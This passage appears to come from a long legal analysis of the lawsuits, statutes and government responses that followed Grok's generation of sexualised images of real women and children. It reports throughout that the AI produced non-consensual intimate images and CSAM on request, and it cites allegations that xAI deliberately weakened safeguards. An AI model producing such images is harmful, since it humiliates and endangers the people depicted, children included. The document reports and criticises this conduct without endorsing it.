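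A picture can also be intimate because of what Grok added to it. Conger and colleagues found that some women appeared drenched in fluids. A picture that realistically shows sexual fluids on a woman's body can meet the definition even if she is wearing a bikini.

Pfefferkorn advised women to request removal even in doubtful cases, because platforms have an incentive to remove such pictures and avoid penalties. The Act also protects platforms from liability when they remove, in good faith, pictures that appear unlawful. This helps women shown in bikini pictures, but critics object that platforms might remove legal material and that the Act gives the person who posted it no way to appeal.

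In *Grok Fakes Are Digital Assault. Make Them a Crime*, Feldman (2026) proposes extending the Act to any fake picture that misuses a person's likeness. This would cover images of people in opaque bikinis, regardless of how much skin is visible. It would also cover far more than sexual images, including satire such as the fake picture of Keir Starmer that Musk shared. Feldman believes Congress could do this without violating the First Amendment, but such a broad criminal law would need careful exceptions.

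### An adult shown nude

Congress had realistic nudes of identifiable women in mind when it passed the Take It Down Act. If a user makes one with standalone Grok and keeps it private, the Act does not apply, because neither the user nor xAI has published it. If the user posts it on X without the woman's consent, they have very likely committed a crime. X has to remove the picture if she asks, and could be criminally liable only if it knowingly published the picture.

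If the reply account posts the nude, xAI is a possible defendant too. The account usually refused full nudity, so there were probably few such pictures on X, but the same analysis applies to see-through clothing if a court considers it intimate. Prosecutors would not have to prove that xAI intended harm if publication caused psychological, financial or reputational harm, which several women have described publicly. The main obstacle would still be proving that xAI acted knowingly.

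The Act also leaves unclear how much context matters. Because Grok's name was on every reply, xAI could argue that no reasonable person would have mistaken the picture for an authentic photo. Prosecutors could answer that the test applies to the picture itself, which looks just as real once someone saves it and shares it elsewhere. Congress could have settled this by stating that labels and context make no difference, but it did not.

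Bloomberg's *Grok’s Sexualized Images Test the Limits of AI Oversight* (2026) reports that the people digitally undressed on X included performers from OnlyFans, a subscription site known for sexual content. Under the rule on earlier exposure, a defendant might argue that such a performer had already exposed her body commercially. The better reply is that she chose to publish particular pictures and did not expose what the fake one shows, but the rule's wording leaves room for the defendant's argument.

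### A child shown in transparent underwear

Suppose a user has Grok put a real, recognisable 12-year-old girl in transparent underwear. Under Congress's 1994 declaration, her clothing doesn't protect the user or xAI. The picture is child pornography if it is a lascivious exhibition of her genitals or pubic area. Prosecutors have a strong case that it is if that area is visible and the picture is plainly sexual.

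The case that an image is child pornography under US federal law is much weaker if it shows a girl only from the waist up, because the definition of lascivious exhibition does not mention breasts. Some of the topless images of girls that the Internet Watch Foundation classed as criminal in Britain might therefore not qualify.

If the picture does meet the definition, knowingly receiving or possessing it is a federal crime, even if no one publishes it. A user could therefore be guilty after making it in private. xAI could be at legal risk even if standalone Grok had shown the picture to only one person, and X could be at risk if it knowingly kept or distributed it.

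The required state of mind is again difficult to prove against the companies. The Supreme Court held in 1994 that a distributor has to know that the material is sexually explicit and that it shows a minor. A user who uploads a classmate's photo and asks for transparent underwear presumably knows both. Prosecutors would have to show that someone at xAI knew or deliberately avoided finding out. Authorities have already arrested several people for using Grok to make CSAM, in some cases because of X's own reports, according to Techdirt.

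If a court decides that the picture is not lascivious, prosecutors could turn to the Take It Down Act's offence for minors. They would have to prove that the picture was intimate despite the underwear, and that the publisher intended to humiliate or otherwise abuse the girl, or to arouse someone. A user's request may be enough to show such intent, but proving that xAI as a company had it would be very hard. This requirement makes the Act less useful against a company when the picture shows a child than when it shows an adult, because in an adult's case prosecutors can prove harm instead of intent.

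The Take It Down Act's criminal provisions do not apply to images that other statutes already cover as child pornography. This exception applies only to the criminal provisions, so X must still remove an intimate image of a child within 48 hours of a valid request.

### What federal officials said and did

Campaigners and lawmakers asked for an investigation almost immediately. On 7 January the National Center on Sexual Exploitation asked the Justice Department and the FTC to investigate X, arguing that federal law can cover AI-made material if it shows an identifiable child (NCOSE (2026)). Three members of Congress who wrote the Take It Down Act, Madeleine Dean, Amy Klobuchar and María Elvira Salazar, also wrote to the department (Dean's office, *Dean, Klobuchar, and Salazar Demand DOJ Investigation*).

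A Justice Department spokesperson said the department would "aggressively prosecute any producer or possessor of CSAM", as quoted by the blog flyingpenguin. "Producer" could include a company whose system makes such images. The spokesperson did not mention pictures of adults in the statement. The department does not appear to have announced an investigation of xAI, and in April it refused to help France with its criminal case.

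Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican who wrote the Take It Down Act with Klobuchar, called the pictures "unlawful" and said X should take them down and add guardrails. Users responded by having Grok make sexualised pictures of Cruz. The Blaze described the pictures of Cruz as obvious violations of the Act, but its examples included some of him in a dress, which would not normally count as intimate. A defendant could argue that mocking a senator is a matter of public concern, though that argument would be weak if the picture were a realistic nude.

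Senator Josh Hawley, another Republican, told NOTUS that xAI was "probably not" a company that should face consequences, because he knew of no federal law it was breaking. This does not necessarily contradict Cruz, since a picture can be illegal even if prosecutors cannot prove that the company knew about it. But Hawley was too confident, given that xAI's own account had published the pictures. Politics may also have played a part. Zoe Lofgren, a Democrat, said that she had invited every Republican on the House science committee to sign a letter to Musk about the images, and that none did.

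An Ohio man became the first person convicted under the Take It Down Act on 9 April 2026, after pleading guilty to using AI to make and distribute intimate images, including of minors, according to the Senate Commerce Committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar Mark One Year of TAKE IT DOWN Act* (2026). In the committee's *Cruz, Klobuchar TAKE IT DOWN Act Leads to Conviction*, Cruz presented the conviction as a sign that "Big Tech" could no longer ignore the problem. The defendant was an individual, so the case did not test whether a company can be guilty under the Act.

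In March, FTC Commissioner Mark Meador said that enforcing the removal duty was a top priority, and CyberScoop wrote that this could quickly lead to a confrontation with companies such as xAI. In May, FTC Chairman Andrew Ferguson reminded 15 large companies, including X, of the deadline. The FTC began enforcement on 19 May and opened a website for complaints about platforms (FTC, 2026). The next day, it sent warning letters to platforms that seemed to have no removal process.

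In January, neither X nor xAI had a formal system for such requests, according to Gizmodo. The Dallas Express reported that X later introduced reporting tools for the 48-hour rule and said it had invested in automation to find known intimate images. Software that looks for known images will miss newly edited ones.

In September, the FTC's *How to report a platform that doesn't take down your intimate images* (2026) still invited people to report platforms that ignored their removal requests. The agency does not appear to have announced any action against X under the Act. X may be removing pictures on time, or the FTC may be investigating without saying so. The FTC can't penalise X under the Act for ignoring requests in January, because the removal duty did not yet exist.

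### The DEFIANCE Act

Congress's main response to the images was the DEFIANCE Act, a bill that would let victims sue. The Senate passed it unanimously on 13 January 2026, during the uproar over Grok, according to Bloomberg's *US Senate Targets Sexual Deepfakes Amid Furor Over Grok Images* (2026). The sponsors had introduced the bill the previous year, so they did not write it in response to the Grok images.

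Under the U.S. Senate's *DEFIANCE Act of 2025* (2025), a person shown in an intimate digital forgery could sue anyone who knowingly made or disclosed it, possessed it with intent to disclose it, or solicited and received it. Each claim requires that the defendant knew, or recklessly ignored, that the person had not consented. A claim based only on making the forgery also requires that the defendant knew of, or recklessly ignored, actual or likely harm to that person.

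The rule on soliciting and receiving fits a Grok user's conduct well. Unlike the Take It Down Act, it would also cover pictures that never leave standalone Grok.

A successful plaintiff could claim a fixed $150,000, or $250,000 if the conduct was connected to sexual assault, stalking or harassment. She could instead claim her actual losses and the defendant's profits from the picture. She would have ten years to sue, and the court could let her use a pseudonym. Under the bill, a label or context showing that the picture is fake would make no difference. That would settle, in civil cases, a question the Take It Down Act leaves open about Grok's public replies.

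The DEFIANCE Act would allow claims against "any person" who knowingly makes a forgery, with no exception for AI developers, although Laurel Lee, a Republican sponsor in the House, told NOTUS that the bill was not about what AI companies should do. A plaintiff suing xAI would still have to prove what the company knew. According to Semblen's *The DEFIANCE Act (S. 1837)* (2026), Senator Cynthia Lummis objected to an earlier version in 2024 because platforms that tried in good faith to remove deepfakes could face many lawsuits. The requirement to prove knowledge or recklessness reduces that risk but does not remove it.

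The bill would do little for most of the women in the January pictures. It largely keeps the existing definition of an intimate image, so pictures of women in ordinary bikinis would still not qualify. It also doesn't say that it applies to earlier conduct, and US courts normally presume that new liability isn't retroactive.

As of 2 December, the House had not voted on the DEFIANCE Act. Alexandria Ocasio-Cortez, the lead Democratic sponsor there, said in January that she was hopeful after repeated conversations with Speaker Mike Johnson. Paris Hilton, who says that more than 100,000 sexual deepfakes of her exist online, joined the sponsors that month and returned to the Capitol on 17 November to ask again for a vote, according to CBS News' *Paris Hilton returns to Capitol to push for House vote* (2026). OpenAI also supports the bill. The campaign group Fight for the Future warns in *Pass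 the DEFIANCE Act!* that supporters will have to start again if Congress adjourns without passing it.

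## US state action and lawsuits against xAI

While the DEFIANCE Act was pending in the House, a city, two states and several of the people in Grok's images sued Musk's companies under existing laws. Judges have so far ruled mainly on procedure, such as which court should hear a case and whether women may sue anonymously. No court appears to have decided whether xAI is liable for an image Grok made.

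It is well established that Grok sexualised an enormous number of photos of real people on request, and that it continued after the companies began investigating. Much of what the plaintiffs say is still unproven, including their claims about why this happened, such as the claim that xAI left out safeguards on purpose.

| Who acted | Date in 2026 | What they did | Law they cited |
|---|---|---|---|
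| California | 14 and 16 January | Investigation, then a cease-and-desist letter | Civil Code section 1708.86; Penal Code sections 311 onwards and 647(j)(4); Business and Professions Code section 17200 |
| Arizona | 15 January | Investigation | "Arizona law", with no statute named |
| 35 attorneys general | 23 January | Joint letter | The federal Take It Down Act, on removals |
| Baltimore | 24 March | Lawsuit | The city's Consumer Protection Ordinance |
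| Virginia | 23 November | Lawsuit | Virginia Consumer Protection Act |
| Oregon | 23 November | Lawsuit | The state's consumer protection statute |

### California and Arizona

California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, opened an investigation of xAI on 14 January, according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk’s xAI Faces California AG Probe Over Grok Sexual Images* (2026). Two days later he sent the company a cease-and-desist letter. Such a letter can't force a company to act, but it warns the company and often comes before a lawsuit.

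*Attorney General Bonta Sends Cease and Desist Letter to xAI* (California Attorney General's Office, 2026) lists the laws Bonta relied on. Section 1708.86 lets people sue over sexually explicit deepfakes of themselves. The Penal Code sections cover CSAM and the distribution of intimate images without consent. Section 17200 bans unlawful business practices, so the state can use it to bring a separate civil case over a breach of another law.

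Bonta demanded that xAI stop making such material and stop "facilitating or aiding and abetting" its creation. The second demand matters because xAI blames its users. Even if a court accepted that the user was the creator, xAI could still be liable for helping.

California's deepfake law had taken effect only two weeks before the letter, according to The Mendocino Voice's *California orders Elon Musk’s AI company to immediately stop sharing sexual deepfakes* (2026), so it may not cover the images from late December. Section 1708.86 also applies only to depictions of nudity or sexual conduct, which excludes most of the bikini pictures.

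Bonta gave xAI five days to confirm what it was doing. He also said he appreciated its recent steps, including X's block on revealing edits. California does not appear to have sued since.

Arizona's attorney general, Kris Mayes, announced an investigation on 15 January and asked residents who had been harmed to file complaints (Arizona Attorney General's Office, *Attorney General Mayes Announces Investigation into X’s AI Chatbot*, 2026). She does not appear to have announced a result.

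### The letter from 35 attorneys general

On 23 January, a bipartisan group of 35 attorneys general, representing 31 states, the District of Columbia and three US territories, sent a joint letter to xAI. California did not sign it, nor did Texas, where xAI prefers to litigate.

According to the North Carolina Department of Justice's *Attorney General Jeff Jackson Leads Bipartisan Coalition* (2026), they asked xAI to explain how it would:

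- make sure Grok could no longer produce non-consensual sexual images
- remove the images it had already made
- act against the users who had asked for them
- let X users decide whether Grok could edit their content

The attorneys general anticipated xAI's main defence. According to Kelley Drye's *35 State AGs Don’t Grok xAI, Issue Letter of Concern*, they acknowledged that other AI services had similar problems and that "bad actors" shared the blame, but wrote that Grok "merits special attention" because xAI had encouraged such images and made them easy to produce. The Washington State Attorney General's Office quoted their conclusion that Grok's ability to produce these images "appears to be a feature, not a bug".

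xAI has gone furthest on the third demand, by suspending accounts and later suing a user. On the fourth, X added a setting that users must turn on for each photo, which is some way short of the control the attorneys general wanted. Ten months after the letter, two of the signatories, Virginia and Oregon, went to court.

### Baltimore's case about broken promises

Baltimore sued first, on 24 March, in the city's circuit court. The defendants are X Corp., two xAI companies and SpaceX. In its *Complaint* (2026), the city argues that they deceived consumers about how safe X and Grok were. It wants civil penalties for each violation, repayments to consumers, the companies' profits from the conduct and a court order to stop it.

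Baltimore is suing under consumer protection law, so it only has to show that the companies made misleading public statements that mattered to consumers. It does not have to prove that a particular bikini picture was illegal.

The city quotes X's published rules, in which X promised "zero tolerance for any forms of child sexual exploitation" and banned intimate images shared without consent. It also cites written testimony that Linda Yaccarino, then X's chief executive, gave the US Senate in January 2024. She wrote that X's ban on child sexual exploitation could cover computer-generated images, and that its rules prohibited putting someone's face on another person's nude body.

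Baltimore argues that the companies were breaking their own rules through Grok. X could reply that a rule for users doesn't guarantee that they will follow it, but the Grok reply account belongs to xAI itself.

The city also claims that the companies acted unfairly, regardless of what they had promised. It argues that consumers could not reasonably avoid the harm because Grok could make a picture of someone without their knowledge. This matches what the women experienced, but a woman who has never used X or Grok may not count as a consumer of either.

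Some of the city's evidence is weak. For instance:

- It presents Grok's post about "lapses in safeguards" as an admission by the companies, although the model almost certainly wrote the post.
- It attributes promises about spicy mode to the defendants but cites a website outside xAI's own domain, so it will have to show that xAI was responsible for that site.
- It describes the Times's estimate of 1.8 million images as covering women, men and children, when the estimate covered only women.

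None of these mistakes is fatal, since the city has enough official statements without them. But they give the defence easy targets.

### Virginia and Oregon

The two state lawsuits of 23 November are similar in approach. Virginia's attorney general, Jay Jones, alleges that the companies removed standard safeguards to promote a "lagging product" (Rankin, 2026, *States sue Musk companies over flood of sexualized images*). "Weak safeguards were not a failure but a feature," Jones wrote. Virginia filed in a state court in Richmond.

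Rankin notes that both states rely heavily on journalists' investigations. Those are enough to start a case, but the states will need internal documents and testimony to prove what executives intended, and a lawsuit lets them demand both.

Virginia also alleges that X made "false, deceptive or misleading" statements in January about stopping Grok from editing real people into revealing clothes. It cites the fact that users could still make such images with the standalone app and website. This doesn't quite prove the allegation, because X's announcement covered only the Grok account on X. Research by Fontana and colleagues would be stronger evidence, because they found that account still making these edits in February and March.

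Virginia wants up to $2,500 for each wilful violation, so the total depends on how the court counts violations. The Virginia Attorney General's Office (2026) says X misled "millions of Virginians" who have accounts. The maximum penalty would be $5 billion if the court counted one violation for each of two million people, but it would be trivial for a company of this size if the court counted each misleading statement once.

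xAI responded that it had acted promptly when "bad actors" found ways to misuse Grok, and that people who try to make such material should face prosecution. Neither state appears to have reached a settlement or obtained a ruling so far.

### xAI's challenge to Minnesota's ban

Minnesota passed a law against nudification technology, and xAI sued to block it before the state had enforced it against the company. Techdirt's *Judge To xAI* (2026) reports that the judge asked why xAI had waited three months to sue if the matter was so urgent. Techdirt disliked both Musk and nudify apps but thought xAI's challenge had some merit, because the law was not narrowly aimed at such apps.

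On 4 September, Judge Donovan Frank refused to suspend the law, even though the Justice Department had supported xAI, according to Raw Story's *Elon Musk suffers setback in crusade to take on law* (2026). Law360's *Musk's XAI Can't Block Minn. Ban On Image 'Nudification'* reports that he found "without hesitation" that the balance of interests weighed heavily in the state's favour. The ruling decided only whether the law should apply while the case continues, so xAI can still argue that the law is unconstitutional.

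The lawsuit is a little awkward for xAI because the company says it strictly prohibits users from undressing real people, yet it was worried enough about a ban on tools that do this to sue. It may fear liability for occasional failures, which is a reasonable concern if the law makes no allowance for good safeguards.

### Ashley St. Clair and the women's class action

Ashley St. Clair sued xAI in a New York state court on 15 January. She asked for damages for emotional distress and an order to stop Grok from making more pictures of her. Her lawyer, Carrie Goldberg, argued that Grok was not a reasonably safe product and that xAI had become a public nuisance, in the legal sense that its conduct harmed the community as a whole.

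xAI had the case moved to federal court in Manhattan the same day. It also sued St. Clair in Texas, arguing that its terms of service required her to bring any claim there. The company was thus demanding money from a woman for complaining in the wrong court about sexualised pictures its product had made of her. Choosing a court in advance is normal in business contracts, but most people whom Grok undressed had not signed up to anything in order to be undressed.

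Other women brought a proposed class action in January, in which a few plaintiffs sue on behalf of everyone in the same position. It remains "proposed" until a judge agrees the claims are similar enough to decide together. xAI may object that each picture is different and that some people consented. The women can answer that everyone's case depends on the same missing safeguards.

xAI has lost two procedural arguments in what appears to be this case. In July a federal judge in California let the women keep using pseudonyms because their fears of harm and retaliation were reasonable, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Unmask Jane Does In Deepfake Suit, Judge Says*. In September the court refused to pause the case or move it to Texas, as Law360's *Grok-Maker Can't Get Deepfake Suit Paused Or Transferred* reports.

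The ruling on names may be important because many women would probably drop a lawsuit if they had to give their names. Several had already found that objecting in public led to more pictures of them.

| Private case | Court | Main complaint | Latest known step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ashley St. Clair, January | New York, moved to federal court | Emotional distress, unsafe product, public nuisance | Dispute over whether the case belongs in Texas |
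| Women's class action, January | Federal court in California | Sexual deepfakes of adult women | Judge refused to pause or move it in September |
| Tennessee teenagers, March | California | CSAM made from their photos | Fourth plaintiff joined in August |
| Abuse survivor's class action, August | Federal court in California | xAI reuses abusive images as training data | Filed |
| Jess Asato, June | High Court in London | Misuse of private information | Filed |

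### The teenagers' case

Three Tennessee teenagers sued xAI on 16 March. They say a Grok user altered pictures of them into CSAM without their knowledge, and they want damages and an immediate order to stop Grok from producing such images. *Another woman joins lawsuit accusing Grok of generating CSAM* (Chen, 2026) reports that a woman joined the case in August over images allegedly made from her childhood photos.

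This case avoids some of the difficulties of the others, because nobody can claim that a child consented and, if the images are as described, xAI can't dismiss them as bikini pictures. The plaintiffs will still have to establish which system made which image. By July they had added a second developer, Stability AI, to the suit, so each company now has a reason to blame the other.

The teenagers' lawyers also have to show that xAI's decisions caused the harm. Their claim about every other major developer's protections is too sweeping, given the failures of Google's and OpenAI's chatbots, but they don't need to prove that those protections were perfect. Evidence that an existing, practical safeguard would have stopped these particular images would help them more.

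### The allegation about training data

In a class action filed in August, a survivor of child sexual abuse alleges that xAI knowingly lets Grok create non-consensual sexual images, including CSAM, and then "recycles those outputs" to train Grok, according to Law360's *XAI Trained Grok On Child Sex Abuse Images, Survivor Says*.

There is no public proof of this, though parts of it are plausible because AI companies often train new models on material from older ones. Workers' accounts to The Washington Post and Business Insider suggest that sexual images, some involving child abuse, reached people working on Grok. The accounts don't show that xAI put the images into training data, knowingly or not. Staff may have been flagging them for removal.

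The plaintiff's lawyers could test the claim by obtaining records of what xAI collected, filtered out and kept. If the records supported the claim, xAI could also face criminal charges, since knowingly possessing CSAM is a federal crime. The damage would also be difficult to undo, because deleting a file doesn't remove what a model has already learned from it.

### Jess Asato's claim in London

Jess Asato, a British Labour MP, sued xAI on 3 June for misuse of private information over fake sexualised pictures of her. In such claims, English courts first ask whether the person had a reasonable expectation of privacy, then weigh that expectation against other people's freedom of expression.

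xAI could argue that a fake picture reveals nothing private, because the body in it isn't hers. English courts have been willing to protect private information even when it is false, so this argument may not get far. The claim also doesn't require nudity. That makes it potentially more useful to women shown in bikinis than much of the criminal law.

Stanciuc (2026), in *xAI's first lawsuit against a user tests who is responsible*, describes Asato's case as a test of whether a developer is responsible for what its users make. xAI can't rely on the main American defence in that case, because that defence exists only in US law.

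### Section 230: whose picture is it?

That defence is Section 230, which Congress passed in 1996. It stops courts from treating an online service as the publisher of information that somebody else provided. If a user posts a defamatory message on X, the victim can normally sue the user but not X.

If a user tags Grok under a woman's photo and asks it to show her in transparent underwear, and the reply account posts the result, a court would consider the defence in three steps. It would first ask whether the company runs an interactive online service, which it clearly does. It would then ask whether the woman's claim treats the company as a publisher. A claim that the company should have removed the picture does, but a claim that it broke a promise may not. The third and most disputed question is whether the picture came from somebody else.

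xAI's best argument is that the picture is the user's. The user chose the woman, supplied or selected the photo and decided what should happen to her clothes. Grok would have made nothing without that instruction. Courts have often protected "neutral tools", which people can use for good or bad purposes, and image editing is an ordinary thing to offer. On this view, Grok is a faster version of Photoshop.

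The opposing argument rests on the statute's definition of a content provider as anyone responsible "in whole or in part" for creating or developing the information. Two parties can therefore be responsible for the same picture, and Section 230 protects a company only from liability for what others provide. The user typed a few words, but Grok produced the body, the fabric and the lighting, and the account published the picture. Baltimore argues that Grok "functions as the creator of these images, not merely a passive tool".

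A 2008 ruling about the flat-sharing site Roommates.com helps show when courts hold a website responsible for content. The site required users to answer questions about sex, sexual orientation and children, then used the answers to match people. A federal appeals court held that the site had helped develop the allegedly discriminatory content, because it contributed to what made the content unlawful. The court did not hold the site responsible for remarks that users wrote in an open comment box.

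xAI would compare Grok's prompt to the comment box. But an open comment box displays what the user wrote, while Grok turns a short request into a realistic picture that did not exist before. If the exposed body is what makes the picture unlawful, Grok supplied the unlawful part. This seems the better reading, and it is shared by people with some authority on the subject. The law's two authors, Ron Wyden and Chris Cox, have said that it does not protect generative AI. Supreme Court Justice Neil Gorsuch suggested the same during a hearing in 2023, although remarks at a hearing don't bind anyone. The question does not appear to be settled by any appeals court.

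X Corp. has a separate and stronger argument because it can say that Grok's posts came from another company, xAI, just as other posts come from users. If a court accepts this, Section 230 might protect the platform but not the developer. Baltimore tries to prevent this by alleging that the companies built, ran and made money from Grok together.

Section 230 also has exceptions. Courts have usually held that the exception for federal crimes doesn't extend to civil lawsuits about the same conduct. Another exception, for intellectual property law, might help a woman who claims that xAI misused her likeness. Appeals courts disagree on whether it covers such claims when they are based on state law.

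### Suing over the product instead

Plaintiffs can try to avoid the question of who made the picture by suing over Grok's design. Product liability law makes manufacturers pay for harm caused by defective products. Their duty to design a reasonably safe product is different from a publisher's duty to check what it prints.

A case about a Snapchat speed filter greatly strengthened this approach. The parents of young men who had died in a high-speed car crash argued that the filter encouraged dangerous driving. In 2021 a federal appeals court let them sue because their claim concerned Snapchat's own design, not anything a user had posted. In 2025 a judge in Florida also allowed product liability claims over a Character.AI chatbot to proceed.

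For Grok, a plaintiff would have to show the following:

- Grok is a product. Companies often argue that software is a service, or that what it produces is speech.
- Its design was defective. The comparison with ChatGPT and Gemini is helpful here, since both refused the requests that Reuters' reporters put to Grok.
- The defect caused her harm. xAI would blame the user, but misuse doesn't excuse a manufacturer who could have foreseen it, and xAI had described this very danger in its own privacy assessment.
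- The law compensates that kind of harm. Product cases have traditionally involved physical injury, while most of the women describe humiliation, fear and damage to their reputations.

The last requirement could be the hardest to meet. Courts may also decide that a product claim is actually a complaint about content. That happened to Matthew Herrick, whose former boyfriend used fake profiles on the dating app Grindr to send more than a thousand men to Herrick's home and workplace. Goldberg, who now represents St. Clair, argued that the app was defective. The federal appeals court in New York ruled against Herrick in 2019, partly because the harm came from profiles someone else had written.

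St. Clair has a better case on this point than the plaintiff who sued Grindr, because Grok made the pictures, whereas Grindr did not write the fake profiles. Her product liability claim does not entirely avoid the Section 230 argument, but the fact that Grok made the pictures helps her on both.

The consumer protection lawsuits try to avoid Section 230 in another way, by relying on the company's own promises, which it can't easily claim somebody else provided. In 2009 an appeals court rejected a woman's claim that Yahoo had carelessly failed to remove nude photos of her that a former boyfriend had posted on fake profiles. But the court let her continue with a claim that Yahoo had broken a promise to take them down.

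### xAI's lawsuit against a user

In July 2026 xAI sued one of its own users, seeking to place responsibility on the user rather than the company. It filed the complaint in a federal court in Texas against a South Carolina man whom police had arrested earlier in the year on charges of sexually exploiting minors. According to Stanciuc, xAI alleges that he used Grok to generate CSAM in breach of its terms of service and designed his requests to defeat its safeguards. It wants damages and a permanent order against him. This is thought to be the first time an AI company has sued a user over something its own system produced.

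A ruling against him wouldn't clear xAI. American courts regularly hold several parties responsible for the same harm, and a user can break a contract while using a product that was also badly designed.

The case carries some risk for xAI because, to win, it has to argue that Grok made CSAM, and plaintiffs in other cases could quote that argument. It also has to show that the man agreed to its terms. In an unrelated privacy case, a California judge found that Grok's sign-up and chat screens did not give reasonably conspicuous notice of the terms requiring users to sue in Texas, according to Law360's *XAI Can't Send Grok User's Privacy Suit To Texas, Judge Says*. A Texas court doesn't have to follow that ruling, and the man may have seen different screens, but he could make the same argument.

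xAI also chose a defendant who suits its theory. It says he worked to get around the safeguards, whereas most of the users who undressed women in January simply asked.

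## Investors, the Pentagon and the app stores

xAI's investors, customers and distributors could have acted against it much faster than a court. Few did so in public. Investors kept funding the company, and the US military went ahead with its plans to use Grok. Apple reportedly threatened to remove the Grok app from its store, but in private.

### The $20 billion funding round

On 6 January 2026 xAI announced that it had raised $20 billion, above its $15 billion target. The investors included Valor Equity Partners, Fidelity, the Qatar Investment Authority, Nvidia and Cisco.

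The funding round is weak evidence of what investors thought of the images. Requests to undress women had risen sharply only nine days earlier, and a deal of this size usually takes weeks to negotiate, so most investors had probably settled their terms before the surge. xAI did not say when each investor committed. Investors could still have known about the problem, since the press had been reporting it since May 2025.

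Tesla's investment is more revealing because it came later. Tesla agreed in January to buy $2 billion of xAI shares, and the companies signed a further agreement on the purchase on 16 January, according to SpaceX's *Amendment No. 2 to Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026). By then Grok had been front-page news for two weeks, and Indonesia and Malaysia had blocked it. But Musk also runs Tesla, so its decision is weak evidence of how an independent investor would have reacted.

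Tesla gained from the deal. Its stake became 19 million SpaceX shares (adjusted for a later stock split), worth about $2.6 billion at the price SpaceX expected in its June share sale.

### SpaceX's purchase of xAI

SpaceX bought xAI on 2 February in a deal that valued xAI at $250 billion. Musk controlled both companies, so the price was not an independent valuation.

The merger made xAI's debts cheaper to finance. In March SpaceX borrowed $20 billion from a group of banks to pay off loans and notes of X and xAI, including notes at 12.5% interest. The new loan's interest rate was at most 1.75 percentage points above a benchmark rate. A lender worried about the Grok investigations might have charged xAI more on its own, but the banks were now lending to a company with a large rocket and satellite business, which largely removed that pressure.

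The merger also gave governments more of the company's business to threaten. In August 2024 Brazil's Supreme Court froze the local assets of Starlink, SpaceX's satellite internet service, over alleged violations by X, which SpaceX did not yet own. SpaceX told investors something similar could happen again. A government in dispute with X over Grok's images might now find it easier to justify acting against Starlink, which earns far more than X.

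### What SpaceX told investors

SpaceX had to describe its legal risks before selling shares to the public, and its filing mentioned allegations that people had used its AI products to make non-consensual explicit images and sexualised content representing children. The company warned that the resulting inquiries could lead to lawsuits, liability and government action, including lost access to some markets, according to The Star's *SpaceX warns that inquiries into sexually abusive AI imagery may hurt market* (2026). It also listed Grok's "Spicy" and "Unhinged" modes as possible sources of regulatory trouble and reputational damage.

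SpaceX warned investors that it could lose customers and markets because of a feature xAI had advertised. US securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks, and a company that has done so is harder to sue if the harm occurs, so the warning does not mean that SpaceX expected these losses.

The most widely repeated figure from the filing is the $530 million that SpaceX had set aside by 31 December 2025 for all litigation losses, across the whole company, that it considered probable and could reasonably estimate. Clubic's *Malgré ses promesses, Grok continue d’héberger des deepfakes sexuels non consentis* (2026) converted it to more than €460 million and wrongly described it as SpaceX's estimate of the legal risks linked to Grok. Zeff and Dave (2026) were more careful in *SpaceX Listed Grok’s ‘Spicy’ Mode as a Risk in Its IPO Filing*, attributing only part of the sum to complaints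 about Grok.

Even that may be an overstatement. The filing gives no figure for Grok and dates the first lawsuits over the images to January 2026, after the accounting period ended. Accounting rules can allow a company to include a later lawsuit if the underlying events happened before the year ended, so claims about the December images could be included, but most of the images came in January.

Two older disputes could account for nearly 60% of the $530 million. A jury and judge had ordered Twitter to pay $172 million, including interest, in a patent case about video sharing, and the European Commission's December fine was worth about $140 million. SpaceX is contesting both and does not say whether the $530 million includes them.

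By August the reserve had fallen to $354 million, according to MLex's *SpaceX, xAI disclose $354 million in accruals for probable litigation losses* (2026). *SpaceX details $350 million in probable litigation losses over AI, privacy, IP* (Swift, 2026) lists the Grok images among several disputes that SpaceX described alongside that figure. The reserve shrank even though Baltimore and the Tennessee teenagers had sued in the meantime, so SpaceX evidently did not expect those cases to add a large, predictable loss. Investors can infer little about the worst case from the reserve, because a company sets money aside for a lawsuit only if it thinks a loss is probable and can estimate the amount.

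### How much say the new shareholders have

The share sale of 12 June raised $75 billion. Four days later SOC Investment Group, a shareholder group, complained to the Securities and Exchange Commission that SpaceX had left out key details about xAI, including the departure of its co-founders, according to Bloomberg Government's *SpaceX IPO Filing Draws Investor Scrutiny Over xAI Omissions* (2026). The departures are only indirectly relevant to Grok's safety, but one of the co-founders who left, Guodong Zhang, had led the team behind Grok Imagine.

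Shareholders who object to how xAI runs Grok can do little to change it. Musk was due to hold about 82.4% of the votes after the sale. To put most kinds of proposal to a vote, shareholders must have held at least 3% of the voting shares, a stake SpaceX valued at about $53 billion, for six months. They must also seek support from holders of two thirds of the votes. The company's bylaws bar shareholders from suing as a class and send most disputes to a business court in Texas.

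Investors can sell their shares, but the share price depends mostly on rockets, satellites and data centres, so a fall caused by Grok's images would be hard to detect. For the same reason, the successful share sale is not evidence for the French prosecutors' theory about X's value.

### The Pentagon

The Defense Department awarded xAI a contract worth up to $200 million in July 2025, days after Grok had praised Hitler on X. Senator Elizabeth Warren questioned the award that September. The same month, the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, agreed to offer Grok to other departments for 42 cents each. xAI was using the low price to get established in government, and it would have lost little revenue if an agency had stopped using Grok.

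On 22 December, just before the surge, the Pentagon said it would add xAI's Grok models to GenAI.mil, its AI platform for military and civilian staff. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth repeated the plan at the height of the scandal, in a speech at SpaceX's Texas base on 12 January, the day Ofcom opened its investigation of X.

In early February a coalition that included Public Citizen and the Consumer Federation of America asked the government to suspend Grok across federal agencies. The groups argued that federal guidance requires agencies to stop using an AI system if they can't adequately reduce its severe risks. Later that month xAI agreed to let the military use Grok on classified systems for any lawful purpose. In March Warren wrote to Hegseth again to ask why the Pentagon had made the agreement.

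The images Grok made of undressed strangers on X have little to do with summarising documents on a military network, where the Pentagon can control who uses the model and turn off its image tools. The stronger objection to going ahead concerns xAI as a supplier. A military buyer depends on its suppliers to act on warnings, and xAI had done little about a foreseeable misuse despite months of warnings.

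The government could have put considerable pressure on SpaceX, because federal agencies provided about a fifth of its 2025 revenue, or roughly $3.7 billion, and can end contracts at their own convenience. But NASA and the military also rely on SpaceX for launches, which makes a threat to cancel less credible. In June SpaceX listed AI products among those it supplied under federal contracts, but did not say how many staff used Grok or for what.

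### Apple and Google

Almost everyone who uses Grok or X on a phone gets the app from Apple or Google. Apple's rules prohibit overtly sexual material and require apps with user posts to filter objectionable content and respond to reports. Google's rules go further and ban apps that claim to undress people, even if the developer calls them pranks.

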